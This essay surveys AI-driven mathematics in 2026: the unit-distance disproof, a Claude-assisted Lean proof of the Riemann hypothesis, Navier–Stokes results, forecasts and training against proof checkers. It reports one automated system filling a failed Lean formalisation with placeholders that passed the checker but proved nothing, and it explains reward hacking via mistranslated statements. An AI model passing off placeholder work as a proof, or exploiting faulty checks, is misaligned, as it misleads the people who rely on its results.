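Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, review earlier results on the largest possible number of unit distances among $n$ points. A suitably scaled square grid has $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs at unit distance for some constant $c$, which is slightly more than $n$. No arrangement can have more than about $n^{4/3}$. Erdős believed the true maximum was close to the grid's count, and perhaps most experts agreed.

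Number theory becomes relevant when we treat each point $(x,y)$ as the complex number $x+iy$. Two points are one unit apart exactly when their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a set with many such differences. Factoring primes produces them. In the complex numbers with whole-number parts, 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing the first factor by the second gives $(3+4i)/5$, which has absolute value 1. A grid with spacing $1/5$ therefore contains many pairs that differ by this number. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, give more such differences but require a finer grid with more points, so the gain is small.

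The model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of larger ones, called number fields. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a single prime can split into $f$ pairs of factors. If there are $k+1$ ways to choose from each pair, there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations. These combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and comparing two in the same class yields a number of absolute value 1. The number of such values must therefore be at least $(k+1)^f$ divided by the number of classes.

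The number of points also grows exponentially with $f$. Suppose that the construction uses at most $B^f$ points and produces at least $A^f$ unit distances, where $A$ is larger than $B$ and neither depends on $f$. Then $n$ points have at least

$$n^{\log A/\log B}$$

unit distances. The exponent is a fixed number greater than 1, which is what Erdős's conjecture rules out.

Keeping $A$ above $B$ is difficult because the number of classes might grow fast enough to cancel the gain. The model avoided this with class field towers, infinite sequences of fields whose complexity stays under control. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build them decades earlier. In Alon and colleagues' explicit example, the exponent is only about $1+6\times10^{-38}$. This refutes the conjecture, but $n$ would need more than $10^{37}$ digits for the extra factor to reach 10.

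Most of the proof's ingredients were familiar. Mathematicians had already used class field towers to construct codes and sphere packings, and the new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in this problem. After reading the proof, Will Sawin simplified it by using one prime instead of several. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Thomas Bloom's explanation of the success. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" in pursuing approaches that people might dismiss, and with a wide knowledge of technical methods.

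The result combined known methods in a way nobody had tried. This is not the same as inventing a theory, but plenty of excellent papers do it too. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals*.

Computer verification proved harder than checking by hand. Park describes one attempt to formalise the proof in Lean that failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The automated system had filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but proved nothing. Another team finished a version by assuming the two deepest theorems it needed. Both theorems are well established, so assuming them casts little doubt on the result, but judging the proof was still largely up to human readers.

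### Have machines met the terms?

Two later announcements also bear on the bet. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

| | Unit distance, May | Ten problems, August | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | discrete geometry, using number theory | several, none mainly number theory | number theory |
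| Mathematical guidance | apparently none | apparently none while finding the solutions | yes, from Alpöge |
| Computing cost | unknown | about $2,000 in all, by OpenAI's estimate | unknown |
| Written paper | people refined the model's text | people prepared manuscripts with the model | a Lean proof, with no conventional paper at first |

The unit-distance result comes close to meeting the bet's conditions on quality and autonomy, but it is in the wrong field. Accounts of the human contribution differ. Newport wrote that mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript and extracted the key parts. Alon and colleagues, who worked from the proof itself, report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. Their account is the better evidence, although outsiders still rely on OpenAI for what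 happened before the proof appeared.

OpenAI's August results suggest that cost will not be the obstacle. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Even if this figure omits failures that made up nine-tenths of the total spending, the average would be about $2,000 per solution, far below the bet's limit. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but not how many, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the announcement. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes the more informative approach of testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

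The Riemann proof is in the right field, and Litt gave such a proof as an example of a single result that would be enough. But he specified that it be autonomous. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the announcement in which Alpöge says he had Claude combine two different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. That sounds like detailed mathematical guidance, even if Claude did most of what followed. The bet is also about papers, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, not as a paper in English.

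On a strict reading, machines have not yet met the terms. Gowers has given his opinion of one result, but only Litt's judgement settles the bet, and neither he nor Besiroglu is known to have announced that it is over. Litt could reasonably wait, since the terms concern the models of March 2030 and he has already said which way he expects to decide. To settle it sooner, someone could repeat First Proof's second experiment with open questions in number theory, a budget of $100,000 for each paper and Litt as a referee.

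## Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis and other prize problems

Litt was willing to concede his bet over a single result if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. Others had also singled out the problem, often as shorthand for mathematics that machines could not do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, years before most forecasters expected one. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems.

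### What the hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula of Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too high (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis is about how large this error can become as the numbers grow.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

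The sum runs over the whole numbers and the product over the primes. They are equal because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann let $s$ be a complex number. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but the function has a unique smooth extension to every other $s$ except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

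Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to $x$. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, whose wave would eventually be much larger. The error is therefore smallest if every real part is 1/2. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is below $\sqrt{x}\log x/(8\pi)$ for every $x$ of at least 2,657. At one million this bound is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

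The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the same claim to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that mathematicians use to study primes grouped by remainder. One of them, for example, is used to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Mathematicians have proved many results in number theory by assuming the generalised hypothesis, so a proof of it would establish all of those results at once.

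Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) reported very little progress toward proving the hypothesis in 162 years and described how people had turned to easier approximations of the question. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Alain Connes published a survey, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with a new way to approximate the zeros. Using only the primes below 13, he reproduced the first 50 zeros, some very accurately, and proved that all his approximations have real part exactly 1/2. To prove the hypothesis this way, he still had to show that the approximations converge to the true zeros as more primes are included.

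### Why people named it in advance

Unlike most open problems, the Riemann hypothesis had a long record of failed attempts, which suggested that persisting with known methods would not be enough. According to Understanding AI, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", unless someone found a new connection between two separate areas. If he was right, a machine that proved the hypothesis would have gone beyond the contest problems and lemmas used in earlier tests.

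Some people also treated an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. In December 2024 Yudkowsky asked his followers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis. He argued that the news was bound to come, so they might as well feel that way already. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT number theorist who was later among the first to check the proof, says in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove the hypothesis is "not one I'd want to meet".

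After the announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI, one that had been named in advance over three decades. The best-known earlier example only partly supports this. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. Bostrom was warning about giving a powerful machine an open-ended goal. He needed a problem that could use up unlimited computing, and his story does not imply that a machine able to solve it must be dangerous.

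### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky also wrote that a week before the proof, forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035". This agrees with the Metaculus forecast that Zvi reproduces from just before the announcement. But the title of the Metaculus question, "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?", does not mention machines. A proof by a person would have counted, and presumably a disproof would have too, so 2035 was a forecast of when anyone would settle the hypothesis. The same forecasters' median for a machine settling it could not have been earlier and was probably later.

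In July 2025 the median was April 2044, with 65 forecasters, according to a list of related questions on the page of casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* They put a quarter of the probability before June 2030 and a quarter after February 2075. Zvi reports that the median was still in the 2040s in July 2026, so it moved at least five years earlier in about four months. In that time OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and then released 706 other results at once. Zvi adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, and he thinks a current median might have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

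Metaculus has another forecast of 2035 that is easy to confuse with this one. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers any of the prize problems, which makes it easier than the Riemann question, but almost all its other conditions are stricter. The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median was December 2035, from only 17 people.

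Other questions had looser rules. The title of Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* does not mention machines, whereas isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. Traders bet play money on the year in Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* They bet on who would prove the Riemann hypothesis, if anyone did, in a much smaller play-money market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

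| Source | Forecast as of | Target | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | January 2025 | another prize problem solved before 2028 | 58% |
| Mantic | July 2025 | AI solves a prize problem | 31% by the end of 2029, 64% by the end of 2034 |
| isinlor | November 2025 | AI solves the next prize problem | 38% |
| Mantic | February 2026 | published proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 20% people with AI, 3% AI alone, 1.7% people alone, 75% no proof |

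The 182 people behind the 58% forecast came closest on timing, if a checked proof counts before Clay awards the prize. Traders in the small market gave a proof too low a chance, but they did well on who would find it, rating a collaboration nearly seven times as likely as a machine working alone.

Short-term forecasts were easier to get right. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people gave a 1% chance that an AI would do so before July 2025, and none did. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 10% chance that another prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

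Tao's guess was later than the crowd's. In mid-October, 35 days before the proof, he said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". He was speculating about a collaboration between people and AI and did not offer the date as a careful forecast. Someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its answer did not account for the possibility that someone might ask because a proof already existed.

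A few people predicted the right year. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and he won $200. Litt took the other side and lost this bet too, about six weeks before the deadline. In July 2026 a writer who posts as Myk published a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, which turned out to be a day after Alpöge's release and the day the Lean developers certified the proof. The match was more luck than foresight, since the proof in the story fits in a tweet.

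### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure and $\nu$ its viscosity, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where $f$ is any outside force that pushes the fluid. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth forever. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the solution stops being smooth after a finite time.

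In the forced problem, a mathematician trying to produce a blow-up can choose both the starting flow and the force $f$, provided that $f$ is smooth. In the unforced problem, $f$ is zero, so the blow-up has to come from the starting flow alone. Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem for Clay allows a smooth force in the versions that ask for a blow-up, so a forced example can satisfy the rules as written. It would still leave the unforced problem open.

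In September 2026 OpenAI announced a blow-up for the forced problem. It had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of machine time if they all ran throughout, and produced a Lean version of the proof. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released forced blow-ups for three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They believed they also had one for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking it in Lean. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing forced blow-ups for several years.

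A dispute over credit followed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Because the people closest to the work disagree about what happened, the case is harder to use as evidence of what machines can do unaided, though the dispute doesn't affect whether the mathematics is right.

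On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a Navier–Stokes result that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Their paper relies on a calculation they did not publish with it. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided whether to award $1 million*, summarising a BBC report, says that people have not yet verified OpenAI's proof as confidently as the Riemann proof.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

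Anthropic had already tried Claude on the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude could not prove it, but Anthropic reported in August that the attempt had led to a new theorem, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied and wrote up. The theorem is that more than two thirds of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line. The previous record, from 2020, was a little over five twelfths.

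The full proof took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on what he calls the Stepanov determinant. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes several approaches in October, a breakthrough on 15 November when Alpöge and Claude combined some of them, and a proof of the generalised hypothesis the next day.

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was proving a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers, and he needed to limit the number $N$ of solutions to an equation. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero counting $m$ times. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted this way, so $mN\le D$ and $N$ is at most $D/m$. For a zero to count several times, the polynomial's derivatives must also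 be zero there. This requirement is the obstacle to using the method on the original hypothesis, because whole numbers have no derivatives.

Alpöge had Claude combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was itself new. For whole numbers, a chain of theta lifts replaced derivatives. These lifts turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each serves the same purpose as one extra count in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to control the primes up to $X$. Alpöge cites this as one of "tens" of such contributions.

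The length of the chain matters because each lift makes the objects in the argument more divisible, and a highly divisible object cannot be very small. For example, a whole number divisible by $2^{10}$ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size. The construction also forces the objects to be small, and both requirements can hold only if the error in the count of primes is small too. A longer chain tightens this limit in proportion to its length, but the penalty for controlling the chain grows with the square of the length. The best compromise is around $\sqrt{X}$, which leads to the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis.

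Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts his collaborator, Claude, had worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and said it "might make zero sense".

Tao's preliminary view was that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory with the study of symmetry. Reacting to an AI-generated breakdown of the code, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. Their descriptions sound more like the new connection that Tao mentioned in March than a new type of mathematics. But nobody can be sure until people understand the proof properly, and the ideas from the simplified setting may be more original than they look.

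### Checking 17 million lines

Mathematicians first had to be sure that the formal statement Alpöge and Claude had proved was the Riemann hypothesis. Other people had written that statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement says that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor of the form $-2(n+1)$ for a natural number $n$, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The formula uses $n+1$ because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

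The Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative (which supports Lean's library) declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, a day after the release. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof did not rely on extra unproved assumptions. Two independent tools had compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

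Lean could have a bug. It checks each step of a proof with a small piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which are unlikely to share a fault. Sutherland ran the proof through several checkers. One called nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took little more than three. He found that the proof relied only on the three basic assumptions that Lean users normally accept. He also used the theorem to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, which would have been a good way to expose an error in the definitions.

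This is strong evidence that the proof is correct, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. The announcement came the day after the company's shares began trading, and a sceptic might reasonably wonder about the timing, which Alpöge himself called "horrible". But anyone with a suitable computer can run the code through a checker. The account of who contributed what, however, rests almost entirely on Alpöge's statement.

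### Shorter versions and explanations

Alpöge had said he was releasing only the code because a full written version would exceed 250,000 pages. On 23 November he admitted that the page count was a joke and apologised. Some news outlets had taken it seriously, and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was still repeating it in December. The code was real, though he conceded that much of it was unnecessary: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*).

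Two days later Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a version of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same results as the original, which was almost 230 times as long as the compact version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and his software found no errors.

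According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of a human one. Nobody can calculate it for this proof until there is a proper written version, and the original 17 million lines would have been a poor basis for it anyway.

Rubinstein is also trying to explain the argument, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version of his account, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says he breaks the basic argument into 15 steps. It also mentions a 1,687-page account by the rh-lean-roadmap project and a 1,155-page one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and no person has independently reviewed either in full.

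The order was almost the reverse for the Kepler conjecture, whose formal proof came sixteen years after Hales announced his written proof.

Others have already tried to build on it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day found that the code compiled but assumed three outside theorems without proving them. Someone still has to confirm that the code states those theorems correctly.

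### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. Masullo aimed to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge did. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, says that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months and that they had expected to spend another year on it. Conrad explained that if they had stayed silent, people would have concluded that human creativity now needed AI.

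The draft is not yet a proof. On page 522, Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Vakil passed on these reports and declined to comment on whether the strategy was sound.

If Masullo's approach is right and he had finished on schedule, a person would have proved the hypothesis around the end of 2027, well before 2035. The Metaculus forecasters would then have been too pessimistic, even if they had been right about machines.

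### Which forecasts have come true

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the $1 million. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years afterwards and general acceptance by mathematicians. Since there was no paper by early December 2026, Clay can't award the prize before the end of 2028 unless it changes the rules.

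Even on a conservative estimate of Claude's contribution, the Riemann proof meets the LEAP panel's target, which requires only substantial help from AI. The Metaculus question about an AI operating independently remains open because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published the proof. The proof also does not meet AI Impacts' target for long-standing problems, which allows no further human input.

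A famous problem can evidently be solved within weeks with a machine doing much of the work. It is unclear how much Claude would have achieved without Alpöge. In August it failed to prove the hypothesis, and in November it succeeded with the help of Alpöge, a mathematician who had said after graduating in 2014 that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. His guidance may explain the difference, but the November model may also have been better, and it had new work by OpenAI to build on. One test would be to give the same model the problem as it stood on 6 October, without the later results or a mathematician to guide it.

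The proof is weaker evidence about theory-building, because Riemann supplied the question and the argument seems to rely heavily on theories people had already developed. If mathematicians find that chains of theta lifts solve many other problems, Claude's contribution will look more like the start of a theory. A correct proof also does not establish understanding, and the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands this one.

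Traders have already turned to P versus NP, the prize problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on real-money markets raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi thinks 5% was too low but the new price is an overreaction. With 37 days left in 2026, the same markets gave a 16% chance of a verified answer before the end of the year.

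## The forecast of superhuman mathematics within a few years

The traders who raised their odds on P versus NP were reacting to a single proof. Some researchers had for years expected machines to overtake mathematicians, mostly because of how developers can train the machines. Their forecasts range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, and they define "overtake" differently.

### Who expects it, and by when

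*Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) reports that Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that computers would beat people at finding and proving new theorems by 2030. He extrapolated from their victories at chess and then Go. Yang-Hui He recalls that he and his colleagues took this for a joke, since there were only two data points. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later, so another equal interval would put mathematics in 2035. To get 2030, Szegedy had to add his own judgement of how much harder mathematics is than Go.

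Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a system that learns to read ordinary mathematics and translate it into a language a computer can check. In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the number theorist Michael Harris quotes his prediction that this could lead to "a human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade", and asks which humans he had in mind. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Szegedy meant the best human problem-solvers, and that he had since brought the date forward to 2026.

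On the day he received the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman said that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years" (Quanta Magazine, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). That puts his deadline at July 2028, the same as that of Litt's market on whether public AI tools will outperform most professionals in every area. Tsimerman has been less definite elsewhere. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal article, quotes him as saying that machines will clearly beat people at solving mathematical problems within a few years. Solving problems is only part of doing mathematics, and a few years could be longer than two. He has named no test or judge, so people could still disagree after the deadline about whether he was right.

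Jacob Hilton, who works on AI safety theory at the research group ARC, defined the target more carefully. His essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the 2025 Olympiad, calls "vastly superhuman" mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years. The machine he describes takes a problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. Hilton deliberately left out the effects of AI speeding up AI research and of a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown, either of which could change the date a great deal.

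Hilton described a "serious possibility" rather than a median date, so his forecast is consistent with thinking the target more likely to be met after 2033 than before. About a year later, he wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that if anything he had underestimated the pace.

Less prominent forecasts cover a similar range. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* forecasts superhuman mathematics within ten years. It leaves "superhuman" undefined because, it argues, any machine that met one reasonable definition would meet the stricter ones within a year or two. *Forward looking* has the nearest date and one of the clearer targets. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will write and check research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical language better than the median professional.

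### Training against a checker

These forecasts rest mainly on a training loop that can run without human solutions. The loop starts with statements, such as the earlier example that $n^2+3n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A program can replace the 3 with other numbers to produce new statements, some true (with 5 or 7) and some false (with 2 or 4).

A model then attempts to prove or disprove each statement, and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects every attempt. Reinforcement learning uses these results to improve the model. Once the model succeeds easily, the program moves to harder statements, such as the claim that $n^2+mn$ is even for every $n$ exactly when $m$ is odd.

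Lean can check a proposed proof against the statement alone, so nobody has to know a solution in advance. A model that learns by imitating human proofs runs out of examples where human knowledge ends. Hilton considers Lean's kind of checking crucial because, to train a machine beyond human ability, developers must be able to verify solutions that no person could have produced. A fixed collection of human solutions doesn't let them do that. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go by playing itself, which was possible because the rules of a game determine who has won.

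Proof assistants like Lean give this feedback automatically, which is why *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls them indispensable to further progress. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* adds that the feedback is free, whereas in most other fields developers have to pay people to grade a model's work. Mathematicians also record their subject entirely in text, so a language model can access all of it.

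The model learns from its successes in this loop, so it needs statements it can sometimes prove. If it proves a statement once in 100 attempts on average, 200 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one proof. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. The model would have to work up to such a statement through easier ones.

A chess program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, but in mathematics somebody has to supply the next problem. Hilton therefore thinks the loop needs a way to generate problems automatically. The problems must cover most of the mathematics that interests people and get harder in small enough steps. He thought existing language models might already be able to generate such problems with careful prompting or some extra training.

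Peter Sarnak, who supervised Tsimerman's doctorate, doubts that a machine could get far this way starting from nothing. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes a test he proposed, in which a prover with no access to outside data or theory has to determine whether the Ramanujan conjecture, which people have already proved, is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail on this and on most theorems whose proofs depend on a developed theory.

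The recent results can't settle the matter, because the language models behind them learned from the published literature before any such training began. They may not need human solutions to the problems they train on, but they still rely heavily on human mathematics.

### Translating mathematics for the checker

Most of the statements worth training on exist only in ordinary mathematical language. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of these statements and their proofs into a formal language, would let the loop use them. Szegedy (2020) drew translation and proving as parts of one system in his conference slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*. Better translation could give the prover more statements to work on, and a better prover could help catch bad translations, since a faithful version of a known theorem should be provable.

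This was an ambitious plan in 2020. Two years later, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. He thinks autoformalisation began to work in earnest in 2026. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude completed that year was about fourteen million lines long.

A mistranslated statement can corrupt the training. For example, if a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't rule out zero, the model earns a full reward for refuting a statement that differs from the theorem. A translation with contradictory assumptions is worse, because any conclusion follows from them. With enough mistakes like these, training would make the model better at exploiting bad translations, which developers call reward hacking.

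Topos Institute (2026) lists four challenges for large-scale autoformalisation, the first of which is whether the formal version is the same as the original. According to the same slides, progress in 2025 was "amazing", but people still checked and corrected the translations.

Developers can also do without formal language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which works entirely in ordinary mathematical language. One part of the system writes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises it, until the second approves it or the attempts run out. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. A mathematician who can read the solutions may find that very useful. But Aletheia's approval would be a much less reliable training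 signal than Lean's, because perhaps one approved solution in six would be wrong.

One of Hilton's readers suspected that the 2025 Olympiad results came from informal checking, and that informal checking might also be enough to reach superhuman mathematics. Hilton agreed that formalisation had not driven those results. He still expected formalisation to matter later, since a developer can compare a model's answers with known ones only while known ones exist. He was not confident about this, but his forecast doesn't depend on it, because the loop can run without Lean if informal checking becomes reliable enough.

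### What the checker cannot reward

Lean accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is of no interest. A program could prove theorems about expressions like $n^2+3n$ forever, and if its reward only counted accepted proofs, it would earn more from these than from difficult theorems. Developers can avoid this by taking statements from research papers, but then mathematicians have already chosen what is worth proving, and the model is not trained to make that choice.

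Hilton's target only requires the machine to answer questions that people ask, not to choose its own, and the training problems only have to resemble those questions. Another of his readers replied that deciding what to prove may be the bottleneck in the formal sciences. If so, mathematicians would still have much of their present job after Hilton's forecast came true, though not after Tsimerman's did.

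The checker also doesn't test whether anyone can follow the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* predicts that machines will soon produce proofs too intricate for a person to understand in a lifetime, because nothing in the training favours readable ones. This is too strong as a claim about all possible training, since developers could reward shorter proofs or pay mathematicians to grade explanations. But human grading is slow and expensive, and the training loop is attractive mainly because it avoids it.

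### Why mathematics might come first

Hilton thinks machines could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still performing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. A checker can verify a proof in minutes, but when an AI manages a small business, it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. Hilton expects developers to collect this slower feedback once it becomes worth the cost. He finds a lag of two to five years or more plausible because they would need to build the means to collect it.

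Hilton also makes a rough calculation from revenue. When he wrote, AI companies earned about 0.01% of world economic output, and OpenAI was forecasting tenfold growth over the next four years. If the whole industry grew at that rate for eight years, its share would reach 1% by 2033. The effect on the economy could be larger, because the companies don't capture all the value they create, but he already considers the growth assumption very optimistic.

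The weak point in Hilton's argument is that it sets aside AI's effect on AI research. Formal proofs and computer programs are closely related, and developers can test many programs automatically. One reader thought that a machine that was superhuman in every easily checked domain could do a lot of the engineering in AI research, and guessed that fully automating that engineering might triple the speed of AI progress. The lag could then be quite short. Hilton replied that AI would probably progress as fast on easily checked software tasks as in mathematics, but that most work in the economy is harder to check. He allowed that AI research might be an exception.

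### A line through FrontierMath

The other ground for the forecast is extrapolation from test scores, usually those on FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI funded. According to He, when Epoch AI launched it in late 2024, the organisers did not expect machines to exceed 5% for years, but scores reached 10 to 25% within months. In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty mathematicians, including He, to Berkeley to write harder problems for a new Tier 4. Each answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits, so that a computer could mark it and a lucky guess was practically impossible.

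The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. For a score $p$, the log-odds are

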